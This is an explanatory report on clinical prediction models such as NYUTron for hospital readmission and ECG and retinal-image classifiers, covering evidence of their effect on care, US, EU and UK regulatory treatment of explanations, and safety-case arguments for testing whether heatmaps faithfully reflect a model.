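NYUTron is a readmission model at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group. In *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a BERT network with 109 million weights on 7.25 million clinical notes, then trained it further on discharge notes labelled by whether the patient returned within 30 days. NYUTron had an AUROC of 0.799 on notes written after the training period, an improvement of 5.36% over a model using LACE, a traditional score based on length of stay, urgency of admission, other illnesses and recent emergency visits.

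From January to April 2022, the researchers ran NYUTron on notes as doctors signed them. Of 29,286 discharges, 3,271 led to a readmission. The model identified 82.3% of these, with an AUROC of 0.787. Only 20.6% of the discharges it flagged led to readmission, so it must have flagged about 13,100, or 45% of the total. A doctor would still have to choose among the flagged patients, and a list of reasons might help if it separated patients with different needs.

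In a much smaller comparison with doctors, six physicians, five of them neurosurgeons or neurosurgery trainees, read 20 discharge summaries and predicted which patients would return. The median physician identified 50% of the readmissions and NYUTron identified 82%. Both had a false-positive rate of 11%, which is one false alarm among the nine patients who did not return. At the same threshold, NYUTron's false-positive rate in the prospective test was about 40%, so the 20 cases are a poor guide to how it performs in practice.

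*The Role of Machine Learning in Predicting Hospital Readmissions*, a review, describes a larger comparison covering 1,183 hospital stays in Dallas. Combining the clinicians' predictions with those of a model based on health records gave an AUROC of 0.70, significantly better than either alone. The clinicians evidently had information about their patients that the model lacked, and an explanation of the model's score could not have supplied it.

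NYUTron's software emails its result to the doctor who signed the note. Jiang and colleagues do not describe any highlighted words or written reasons in that email. NYUTron cuts every note off at 512 tokens, while the notes in the prospective test averaged about 1,180 words, so a heatmap would need a warning about how much of the note the model had processed. Without one, a doctor who saw no highlight on a sentence about an infected wound could assume that the model had given it little weight, when the sentence had actually been cut off.

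After the test, six physicians reviewed 100 of the readmissions that NYUTron had predicted correctly. They classified 61 as unplanned and 27 as preventable. At that rate, a hospital would have to act on about 18 flagged patients to reach one preventable readmission. NYUTron's average predicted probability was much higher for returns the hospital had already planned (82%) than for unplanned ones (32%). The researchers found this by sorting the readmissions into types, though highlighted words might also have revealed it.

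The test was non-interventional, so it measured predictions and not their effect on care. In 2023, NVIDIA, which helped develop NYUTron, said that the system had processed more than 50,000 discharges and that a trial of interventions based on its predictions was planned. NYU Langone Health's *Creating Foundational AI Models for the Health System* describes the model as in use and reports that its performance dropped between the Manhattan and Brooklyn hospitals until the team retrained it on local data.

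### Acting on a predicted readmission

*An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) lists a lack of explanations as one of three barriers that keep readmission models out of clinics. Yet hospitals have adopted models whose workings they could not disclose. *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring* (Gallagher, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes two years of using a commercial model at Duke University's three hospitals in North Carolina. Epic, which supplies the hospitals' record system, built the model with LASSO, a form of regression that gives each selected variable a fixed weight. Anyone with the weights could calculate each variable's exact contribution to a score, but Epic keeps the variables and weights secret.

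Staff saw a score from 0 to 100, colored red, yellow or green. The published screenshot also contains risk variables, which the researchers blurred at Epic's request, so staff may have seen more than the paper shows. The hospitals marked the top 25% of scores red because that was how many patients they could help. Between 22 and 25% of patients with red scores were readmitted, compared with 10 to 12% of all patients. The model could therefore find patients at higher risk, but the overall readmission rate stayed stable during the two years.

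Other hospitals have reported fewer readmissions after introducing a model together with extra care. Romero-Brufau and colleagues studied a commercial tool at a hospital in La Crosse, Wisconsin. *An AI-driven clinical care pathway to reduce 30-day readmission* describes a smartphone app for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in Houston. *Expanding care coordination in an integrated health system through causal machine learning* (Marafino, Plimier and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised evaluation at 19 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in California.

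| Setting | Output of the model | Comparison | Readmission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Crosse | Risk category, risk factors and recommended actions | Before and after, with control hospitals | 11.4% to 8.1% (controls 9.3% to 8.8%) |
| Houston | Risk percentile | Before and after | 8.6% to 6.2% |
| Kaiser Permanente | Predicted benefit from follow-up care | Randomised, 9,959 low-risk patients | 8.2% with usual care, 7.7% with the programme |

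The La Crosse tool came closest to giving staff an explanation. According to *Digital Health Technologies for Post-Discharge Care after Heart Failure Hospitalisation*, each patient's report listed risk factors and targeted advice chosen from 26 possible recommendations. After adjustment for the control hospitals, readmissions fell by 25%. The advice and the extra care that followed could have produced this result without the list of risk factors, and no group of staff received the recommendations alone for comparison.

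Kaiser Permanente's evaluation shows why the other two results need caution. The difference between its randomised groups was not statistically significant (risk ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.07). But the ratio of observed to expected readmissions fell from 0.97 before the trial to 0.79 during it, a drop of about 19%. Since the two groups differed by only 6%, most of that drop must have had another cause. In a simple before-and-after study, the whole drop could have looked like an effect of the programme.

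Comparing patients within the earlier period would have misled in the opposite direction. Before randomisation, case managers had themselves chosen some low-risk patients for the programme, and 12.5% of those patients were readmitted or died, compared with 9.9% of the others. The managers had probably picked people who seemed likely to do badly.

The Kaiser model estimated how much the programme would reduce a patient's risk, rather than the risk itself, because the people most likely to return are not always the ones a phone call can help. Po, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, make the same distinction for discharge nurses. Among people insured by Medicaid, the US programme for people with low incomes, *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* found fewer acute care visits when staff chose patients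 by predicted benefit instead of predicted risk. Selecting by risk tended to find people with several long-standing illnesses, while selecting by benefit found more people with a new diagnosis, a new medicine or a refused insurance claim. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a risk score would therefore not show a nurse which patients a call is likely to help.

Follow-up care appears to reduce readmissions on average. Pattar, Ackroyd and colleagues (2025), in *Electronic Health Record Interventions to Reduce Risk of Hospital Readmissions*, combined 41 randomised trials and found 17% lower odds of readmission within 30 days. The effects varied so much that a new trial could plausibly find anything from a large benefit to a doubling of the odds. Most of the interventions involved remote monitoring or contact with a health professional, so the result provides little evidence about prediction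 models and none about their explanations.

### What an ECG app displays

ECG machines have long printed the QRS duration next to a suggested diagnosis, which lets a clinician check one of the diagnostic criteria for bundle branch block. PMcardio, a smartphone app with European approval, takes a photograph of a 12-lead ECG, returns several possible diagnoses and labels the most likely one "high confidence". If the user enters details such as age and symptoms, it can also suggest how to manage the patient.

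Unlike a heatmap for the predicted class, this display lists other diagnoses the ECG might show, but it does not show which part of the tracing supports each one. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence-powered smartphone application in the UK clinical settings*, Kassem, Folkes and colleagues (2025) worry that the less likely diagnoses could confuse inexperienced staff. For example, a junior doctor might call out an emergency team unnecessarily if the app lists a heart attack as a remote possibility.

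One study compared an ECG-reading app with 76 doctors and paramedics on eight ECGs. Only 51% of participants recognised LBBB, while the app diagnosed all eight ECGs correctly. With only eight ECGs, a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 63%. The ECGs also came from a public online library, so the app's developers might have trained it on them. The participants worked without the app, so the study does not show whether the app's list of diagnoses would have helped them.

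### Testing explanations during routine use

Routine records from Navarre showed that one GP continued to reject most referral proposals across more than 10,000 sets of photographs, and that the doctors changed their standards when image quality fell. A short reader study with a fixed set of photographs would have missed both. Hospitals can use their records to measure how long doctors take and how often they override the model, although overrides can also fall because a circle misleads the doctor.

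The hospital could measure the effect of the circles by hiding them for a random half of the retinopathy referral proposals and leaving everything else unchanged. If GPs accept about half of the proposals without circles, detecting a rise of five percentage points would take about 3,100 cases, roughly as many as the programme produced in three and a half years. An ophthalmologist would also have to grade the cases independently, so that the hospital could tell whether the circles improved GPs' decisions or only made them accept more proposals.

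Measuring missed disease requires a separate check of patients who were not referred. If an ophthalmologist reviewed 300 randomly chosen non-referrals and found no missed cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or about 168 missed cases among the roughly 16,800 non-referral proposals in Navarre.

A similar test of a readmission model could show reasons for a random half of the flagged patients. Detecting a fall in their readmission rate from 20.6% to 18.6% would take about 12,400 patients, fewer than NYUTron flagged in four months. Adding reasons to a score probably has a smaller effect, and detecting a fall half this size would take about four times as many patients.

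## What regulators ask of explanations

In the United States, software that predicts readmission from notes may be exempt from medical-device regulation if clinicians can review the basis of its advice for themselves. Software that reads ECGs or retinal photographs cannot qualify for this exemption, however well it explains its predictions. Most other rules call for information about the model as a whole. None of the binding rules described below includes a test of whether an explanation is faithful.

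### The US exemption for decision-support software

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some clinical software from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, does not review such software before it goes on sale. Decision-support software has to meet four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

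1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as ECG electrodes.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

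The criteria are law. FDA's interpretation, issued on 29 January 2026, is not binding, and a developer may meet the criteria in another way.

The ECG and retinal models both fail the first criterion for exemption. FDA counts ECG waveforms and QRS complexes as patterns, and any image taken for a medical purpose as a medical image. Even enhancing an image counts as processing it, so NaIA-RD, which shows contrast-enhanced photographs to GPs in Navarre, would fail the criterion in the United States. FDA's examples of devices also include software that highlights abnormalities in an image and assesses their severity, so adding a heatmap cannot make a retinal model exempt.

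The criterion depends on the input rather than the disease. FDA treats the words "atrial fibrillation" in a cardiologist's ECG report as medical information, and software that uses them can still qualify. Software that diagnoses atrial fibrillation from five successive intervals between heartbeats cannot qualify, even if it takes the intervals from the patient's record, because FDA regards them as a pattern.

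A readmission model that uses only notes meets the first criterion, and FDA lists discharge summaries as an example of medical information under the second. But accepted medical sources must support the information's relevance to patient care, which is easy to show for a diagnosis or a list of medicines. A BERT model also processes ward headings and staff names, which can affect its prediction but have no accepted medical meaning. The guidance gives no example of a network that processes a whole note.

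The third criterion is also uncertain for readmission. FDA considers that software fails it by giving a specific output or directive instead of options for the clinician to consider. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, however, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. It calls this enforcement discretion. Readmission scores do not appear among its examples, but three are similar:

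| Prediction | Information used | FDA's position |
|---|---|---|
| Future cardiovascular events | Weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Enforcement discretion, but not if the software predicts events in the next 24 hours |
| Death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Patient characteristics and published evidence | Enforcement discretion |
| Hospitalisation for heart failure | Daily heart rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure or other wearable data | Regulated device |

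A 30-day score that helps staff plan follow-up care at discharge resembles the transplant example, because clinicians have time to consider it. A score that uses daily measurements from heart-failure patients at home is closer to the last example, which FDA considers time-critical.

A hospital might instead use readmission scores only to forecast how many beds it will need. That use might qualify, without any explanation for clinicians, for the Cures Act's separate exclusion for software that supports the administration of a health care facility. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) lists this exclusion alongside the one for decision support.

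### What clinicians must be able to review

Most of the information FDA recommends providing under the fourth criterion describes the software as a whole. Developers should state its purpose, its intended users and patients, and the inputs it needs. They should also describe in plain language how the algorithm works, which data they used to develop it, and how it performed in clinical studies. FDA does not consider the criterion met if the decision is urgent, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice.

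Some of the recommendations concern the individual patient. The output should include relevant information about the patient and identify missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs. For NYUTron, that could include a warning that it had cut off a long note. FDA adds that clinicians will understand the software's recommendation better if they can see how it applied its logic to the patient.

One of FDA's examples comes close to requiring an explanation of each prediction. The software analyses a patient's record, including the report of her latest mammogram, and lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and disclosed its purpose, users and outputs. It still fails the fourth criterion, for three reasons:

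- It does not adequately disclose which information from the record it considers.
- It gives too little detail about the development and validation data for a clinician to judge whether the results apply to other patients.
- It does not identify the key variables that influenced the recommendations.

A list of highlighted phrases could be one way to identify the key variables in a discharge summary. FDA does not prescribe a format for showing these variables or a method for checking that they are the ones the model used. It says developers may sometimes need usability testing. This testing can show whether clinicians understand the display, but not whether the display exaggerates the risk, as the highlighted words did in the chest-pain example.

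When deciding which software qualifies for the exemption, FDA also considers automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. A clinician may follow wrong advice or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. FDA does not, however, ask developers of exempt software to measure how often clinicians accept its errors.

The 2026 guidance relaxed the 2022 version. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026), a summary of the algorithm now needs only enough detail for the intended user to understand the basis of a recommendation. Urgency no longer counts against software under the third criterion, but still does under the fourth. Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that FDA still applies the same test whether or not a recommendation comes from AI.

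Of the three tasks, readmission prediction is the one where explanations matter most for exemption from device regulation, and also the one where they are hardest to check. A model that detects right bundle branch block (RBBB) would remain a regulated device even if its explanation map were perfect.

### Guidance for regulated devices

FDA's main guidance on AI in regulated devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is a draft marked "Not for implementation", so manufacturers do not have to follow it. It covers marketing applications and the management of a device throughout its life. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), it encourages manufacturers to explain in the labelling what the AI does, its limitations and how to use it, which is information about the model as a whole. In October 2026,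 Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing the guidance was one of FDA's top priorities for the following 12 months.

FDA's guidance on planned changes is final, and National Law Review dates the current version to 18 August 2025. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future modifications to a model and how the manufacturer will test them. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The guidance is about controlling changes to the device rather than giving clinicians reasons for each prediction.

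Retraining under such a plan could still affect explanations, because a model's heatmaps can change even if its accuracy stays the same, as in the Utrecht study. Manufacturers can check for this by including the displayed explanation in the plan's tests.

### Predictive tools in US patient records

Separate federal rules cover electronic health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for this software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. The HTI-1 rule added requirements for predictive tools.

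HTI-1 clearly covers readmission scores. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) quotes the rule's definition of a predictive tool, which includes any technology that supports decisions with predictions based on relationships learned from training data. The definition applies regardless of the tool's risk level or intended use, so it avoids the uncertainty in FDA's criteria.

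Since January 2025, certified software that supplies such a tool has had to give users 31 pieces of information called source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes them as covering the tool's developer and funding, its intended use and known risks, the data it learned from, and its validation, performance and maintenance. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists out-of-scope uses among them. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encourages clinicians to ask developers to show them the source attributes.

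From this information, a nurse can learn that a readmission model was trained on patients at another kind of hospital, but not why one patient has a high score. Developers also had to analyse the risks of their predictive tools, including whether users could understand the tools. HTI-1 did not specify a test of faithfulness for this analysis.

ONC has withdrawn these requirements. Its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) explains that the rule removes all the source-attribute requirements and the risk-management requirements for predictive tools. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026.

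ONC presents HTI-5 as a way to reduce the burden on developers and free resources for innovation. ONC kept 39 of the programme's 60 certification criteria unchanged, after proposing to keep only 19. The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to retain the decision-support requirements as well, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). The association also argued that removing the programme's privacy and security criteria could shift risks and costs from developers to hospitals.

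Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) advises developers to check their obligations under those contracts, FDA requirements and nondiscrimination laws. Developers who rely on the decision-support exemption still have a reason to disclose the training data and validation results, because FDA recommends this under the fourth criterion. A large hospital group may be able to insist on more, but a small hospital has less bargaining power.

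### Joint principles and the United Kingdom

In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the United Kingdom's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. They define transparency as clearly communicating appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. They define explainability as how well people can understand an explanation of that logic.

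The words "when available" allow for devices whose logic the manufacturer cannot explain. The principles are voluntary, and they do not require an explanation of each prediction or set a test of faithfulness. By their definition, a heatmap that clinicians found easy to understand could improve explainability even if it misrepresented the model.

The United Kingdom's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 do not specifically require AI devices to explain individual predictions. The MHRA works with companies on regulatory problems that AI devices raise through its AI Airlock, and explainability was one of the subjects of the first pilot. The Airlock can inform future guidance, but taking part does not authorise a product, and its findings do not bind other manufacturers.

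### The EU AI Act and medical-device law

The European Union regulates most diagnostic AI under two laws. The Medical Device Regulation covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as the diagnosis, prediction or prognosis of disease. Software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions generally belongs to class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI devices that need this assessment as high-risk and adds requirements. Manufacturers can combine the documentation for the two laws.

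Three articles of the AI Act concern explanations:

- **Article 13** requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps to explain its output.
- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it. The article mentions interpretation tools as one possible aid.
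- **Article 86** gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions. The deployer must explain the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision.

Articles 13 and 14 do not expressly require a heatmap or a list of reasons for each prediction. A manufacturer might argue that clear instructions, measured accuracy and a well-designed display are enough. If the device includes heatmaps, the requirement for correct interpretation gives the manufacturer a reason to test them, but neither article specifies a method. The Medical Device Regulation requires evidence of safety and performance but also sets no specific test of faithfulness.

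Article 86 is closer to a right to individual reasons, but it applies only to uses listed in Annex III of the Act. ECG and retinal models are normally high-risk because they are medical devices, which come under Annex I, so Article 86 does not give a patient the right to an explanation of a retinopathy grade. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential public services, including health care. A readmission model might be covered if a public hospital used it to decide which patients qualify for home visits.

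Even then, the right covers the decision, not the network's internal calculation. The hospital could explain that it offers visits to patients above a certain score, that this patient's score was too low and that a nurse reviewed the case. The hospital might not need to provide an attribution map. The right also applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

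The original timetable applied the high-risk requirements to Annex III systems from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A separate proposal in December 2025 would move medical devices to a part of Annex I where most of the high-risk requirements would not apply directly. Neither proposal changes the law until the EU adopts it, so manufacturers need to check the current consolidated text of the Act before relying on these dates.

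### How the rules apply to the three tasks

The table is based on the assumptions that each model supports a clinician's decision and that the readmission model takes only notes as input. The last column follows the AI Act as adopted in 2024.

| Task | US device rules | Effect of an explanation on US status | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle branch block | Device, because it analyses an ECG waveform | None | High-risk as a medical device; Articles 13 and 14 |
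| Diabetic retinopathy | Device, because it analyses a medical image | None | High-risk as a medical device; Articles 13 and 14 |
| 30-day readmission | Possibly exempt or under enforcement discretion | Clinicians must be able to review the basis of the advice | Depends on the intended use; Article 86 may apply if the model helps decide eligibility for public health care |

Adding an input can move a model into another category. If a readmission model also analysed the patient's ECG tracing, it would fail the first US criterion and lose the exemption. It would still meet that criterion if it used only the cardiologist's written interpretation of the ECG, even though a machine might have generated the wording.

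## Using explanations in a safety case, and the gaps that remain

The rules include no test of faithfulness, so a manufacturer that wants to cite heatmaps as evidence has to justify doing so, usually in a safety case. In it, the manufacturer states what must be true for the system to be acceptably safe in a particular setting, links each statement to evidence and explains why the evidence is sufficient. Engineers already write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft.

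### How AMLAS links claims to evidence

Engineers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) to extend safety cases to machine learning. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) includes cancer screening among its examples, so the method also applies to tools that only advise a clinician.

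An AMLAS argument is a tree with a claim at the top, such as "the detector meets its safety requirements in this hospital". Engineers use a strategy to divide this claim into smaller ones, until each is narrow enough for a test result or a document to support it. They also record the context in which a claim holds and the assumptions it depends on, so a reviewer can dispute one part of the argument without rejecting all of it.

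*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must recognise stop signs. The safety requirement is to detect a sign in the correct place in 95% of video frames within 80 metres. The engineers translate this into a minimum score of 0.90 on a measure that combines detection and location accuracy, and require the model to maintain that score in rain, fog and glare. Because nobody can measure safety directly on a test set, they must also show that a model with this score would meet the original requirement.

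The table applies the six AMLAS stages to a hypothetical RBBB detector.

| Stage | What the developer establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | How the model could contribute to harm in its setting | It misses RBBB after a hospital replaces its ECG machines |
| Requirements | Measurable targets for performance and robustness | Minimum sensitivity and specificity on every type of machine |
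| Data | Relevant, complete, accurate and balanced examples | Complete and incomplete blocks from each machine |
| Learning | Reasons for the choice of model and training method | Why a ResNet suits the task |
| Verification | Results on data kept apart from development | Sensitivity and specificity for each machine |
| Deployment | Performance on the real equipment, and monitoring | A check of the detector inside the hospital's software |

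Hawkins and colleagues always require targets for performance and robustness. They treat interpretability as a "soft constraint", which becomes a safety requirement only if the developer links it clearly to a safety outcome. A developer could argue, for example, that a heatmap helps clinicians reject false alarms, but would then need evidence that it does. Showing only that clinicians like the heatmap would not make interpretability a safety requirement.

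*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a reusable argument that a model is sufficiently interpretable. The developer has to show that the explanation is faithful and of the right type, reaches the right people at the right time and place, and is in a format they can understand.

Their example is a DeepMind system for retinal scans. One network divides the scan into types of tissue, and a second network makes a diagnosis from that tissue map. Ward and Habli consider this structure faithful by definition, because the map is the second network's input. They are right about the structure, but their argument leaves both networks unexplained. A scanner artefact could still distort the map, and clinicians cannot see how the second network weighs the tissues.

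According to the University of York, health software manufacturers who appraised AMLAS found that it closely matched their practice but needed some additions for health care. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* supplies such additions, and *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes a framework for building explanations into the health service's safety work.

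### The dispute over explanations as safety evidence

Engineers normally check safety-critical software against a specification. A neural network has none, because its developers supply examples instead of rules. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021), Jia and colleagues argue that explanations can partly fill this gap by showing what a model has learned, which clinicians can then compare with medical knowledge before anyone uses the model on patients.

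One published safety argument covers a model that advises when to take a patient off a ventilator. It includes the claim that the explanation method suits the model, and a separate claim that the features the model relies on are clinically associated with the outcome. The case for using explanations as evidence is strongest for detecting shortcuts, because a high AUROC on data from the same hospital cannot reveal them. SHAP scores helped reveal a shortcut in the spinal-surgery model.

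Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue against using explanations to support decisions about individual patients. They describe how current methods fail in such cases, recommend rigorous validation inside and outside the developer's hospital, and warn against requiring explainability for clinical use. Validation directly measures whether the model works. An explanation is another possible source of error, which a clinician cannot check from a single patient's case.

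Outside validation can reveal changes in performance that heatmaps cannot measure. *ECG-XPLAIM* (Pantelidis, Ruipérez-Campillo and colleagues, 2025) describes an ECG network with built-in Grad-CAM heatmaps, trained on American ECGs from MIMIC-IV and tested on the German PTB-XL collection. Sensitivity for RBBB rose from 0.950 to 0.996, but it fell from 0.928 to 0.714 for a block in one division of the left bundle, and from 0.930 to 0.691 for a long QT interval. These figures do not show whether the network had learned the wrong signs or the two collections define the conditions differently.

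The two positions conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Jia and colleagues use explanations mainly to examine a model during development, and accept that explanations alone cannot establish safety. Ghassemi and colleagues object mainly to using explanations at the bedside. In *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek take a middle position. They argue that explanations can help verify that a model is reliable or fair, but that a model can be reliable or fair without them, and that the benefits of explanations still need to be proven in practice.

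The value of a reassuring explanation remains in dispute. If a map marks something unexpected, the developer can investigate by editing the input, so an unfaithful map wastes some time but does little harm. If the map marks what everyone hoped to see, the developer usually investigates no further, so if the map is unfaithful, the fault remains. Explanations are therefore more useful for suggesting faults than for showing that a model has none.

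*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) puts the objection more strongly. When a second, simpler model is used to explain the first one's predictions, the first model still makes the decisions. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. This criticism is weaker for models that compute their prediction from what they display, such as the sparse BagNet for retinal photographs.

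Later work has mostly supported the sceptics on bedside use. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports that Ghassemi's own research suggests people trust explainable AI more even when it is less accurate. The Michigan-led trial of biased models did not show that explanations protect clinicians from such models. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose separating three layers of evidence: how well the model predicts, how faithful its explanations are, and how they affect clinical decisions. A safety case could give each layer its own branch, so that good results in one could not substitute for missing results in another.

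### A worked argument for right bundle branch block

Developers increasingly use attribution maps to check that a network relies on clinically meaningful features, as Arends and colleagues note. Pantelidis and colleagues, for example, inspected Grad-CAM maps of correct and incorrect predictions and found that they highlighted physiologically relevant parts of the ECG. Suppose that the manufacturer of an RBBB detector measures this agreement and builds the following argument:

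1. The hazard is that the detector has learned a quirk of the old ECG machines and will miss RBBB when a hospital replaces them.
2. The safety requirement is that sensitivity and specificity stay above set limits on every type of machine.
3. The manufacturer claims that the detector relies on the shape of the QRS complex, which comes from the heart and not from the machine.
4. The evidence is that Integrated Gradients maps have a normalised coverage of 94% for the QRS region that guidelines identify.

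The step from the evidence to the claim fails. The detector may well rely on QRS shape, but the coverage could be almost as high if it did not. Suppose that reviewers initially give the claim a 70% chance of being true. Suppose also that 95% of detectors that rely on QRS shape would score this well, and that 85% of other detectors would too, because the method tends to mark tall waves whatever the network uses. The probability that the claim is true then becomes

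$$\frac{0.70\times0.95}{0.70\times0.95+0.30\times0.85}\approx 0.72.$$

These percentages are invented, but they show why a high score can be almost no evidence that a detector works properly. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a faulty detector would get the same score, which the manufacturer has not measured.

The inference depends on at least five assumptions. Earlier findings undermine each of them, and each needs different evidence to repair it.

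| Assumption | Finding against it | Evidence that would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage would be low if the detector used another signal | The raw ECG, treated as a map, scores 42% | Coverage for a network with random weights and for one trained to use a planted signal outside the QRS complex |
| The choice of method makes little difference | SmoothGrad scores 12% where Integrated Gradients scores 94% | A method and pass mark chosen in advance, with results for every method tried |
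| A marked QRS complex means that its shape mattered | Heart rate or a pacing spike could produce marks in the same place | Separate edits to shape, rate and spikes |
| Correct detections represent all predictions | The coverage study included only correctly detected patients | Results for missed blocks and false alarms |
| The maps describe the detector on sale | Retraining changes maps while the AUROC stays above 0.95 | The same tests on the released version |

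The editing experiment would contribute most. The manufacturer could take 300 ECGs that the detector correctly identifies as RBBB and replace every QRS complex with one of normal width and shape, leaving the rhythm and background noise unchanged. A detector that relies on QRS shape should then report no block, while one that relies on a machine's electrical hum should still report it. If 290 of the 300 predictions change, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of predictions that would change is about 94% to 98%.

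The detector might also change its answer because the edited tracing looks strange. Equally large edits to the T wave would test for this, and they should change few predictions if the detector relies on QRS shape. The manufacturer could also use real recordings from people whose RBBB comes and goes, comparing two ECGs from the same person and machine, one with the block and one without. If 90% of detectors that rely on QRS shape would pass these tests and only 10% of others would, passing them raises the probability that the claim is true from 72% to about 96%.

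Even proof that the model relies on QRS shape would not fully meet the safety requirement, because a new machine might filter the signal and alter that shape. When Pantelidis and colleagues filtered their ECGs before training and testing, sensitivity for paced rhythms fell, probably because the filter weakened the pacing spikes. The manufacturer therefore still has to measure sensitivity and specificity on each type of machine. Those results support the requirement directly, with or without a heatmap. The claim about QRS shape is useful mainly for machines that nobody has tested yet.

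### How the argument changes for retinopathy and readmission

For diabetic retinopathy, the claim would be that the model's grade depends on the lesions that define that grade. A map's overlap with outlined lesions is weaker evidence than QRS coverage, because the standard outlines omit new vessels and beaded veins, and a map cannot show whether the number of haemorrhages affected the grade. Editing the photograph can test whether the number matters. If a photograph is grade 3 only because each quadrant has more than 20 haemorrhages, removing most of them from one quadrant should lower the grade to 2. Adding a camera's tint should not change the grade.

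The safety case also needs a separate branch of argument for the reference grades. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which the same retinal model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled disagreements over the reference grades by discussion than when the researchers took a majority vote. An apparent failure of the model or its map can therefore be an error in the reference grade.

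The developer of a readmission model cannot show that it relies on the correct words, because there is no reference region to compare them against. The developer can argue instead that the predicted risks are accurate on each ward and for each patient group, and that predictions do not change when someone moves a note into another ward's template. The main hazard of the explanation is that it could exaggerate one patient's risk, leading a nurse to give that patient a home visit that someone else needs more. A reader study that scores clinicians' probability estimates with and without the highlights would provide evidence about this hazard.

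### Gaps in the evidence, with possible remedies

No standard specifies how faithful an explanation must be, so a manufacturer can call almost any score sufficient. Jia and colleagues found no agreed measures for evaluating explanations, and Paterson and colleagues still list precise measures for machine-learning safety requirements in general as an open question. *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology* (Salih and colleagues, 2024) found that 43% of the studies it examined did not assess the quality of their explanations. A universal threshold would be hard to justify because scores depend on the model and the test. However, each safety case could include a pass mark, set in advance relative to controls such as a random ranking and a network with a known fault.

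Developers also choose the explanation method, and can try several before deciding which to report. If each uninformative method has a 10% chance of producing convincing maps, independently of the others, a developer who tries 12 of them has a chance of $1-0.9^{12}$, or about 72%, of getting convincing maps from at least one. Developers have to justify their choice of method when the safety case includes separate claims about it, as in the ventilator argument. Recording the method and its settings before seeing any maps, and reporting the rejected methods, would limit this selection further.

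Retraining complicates change control because the old evidence that the explanations are faithful no longer applies, even if the model's accuracy is unchanged. Jia and colleagues say developers must regenerate explanations whenever they update the model. Comparing old and new maps on a fixed set of cases would detect a change but could not show whether it was an error, so the change plan should also require developers to repeat the editing experiments, and it should set limits on the results.

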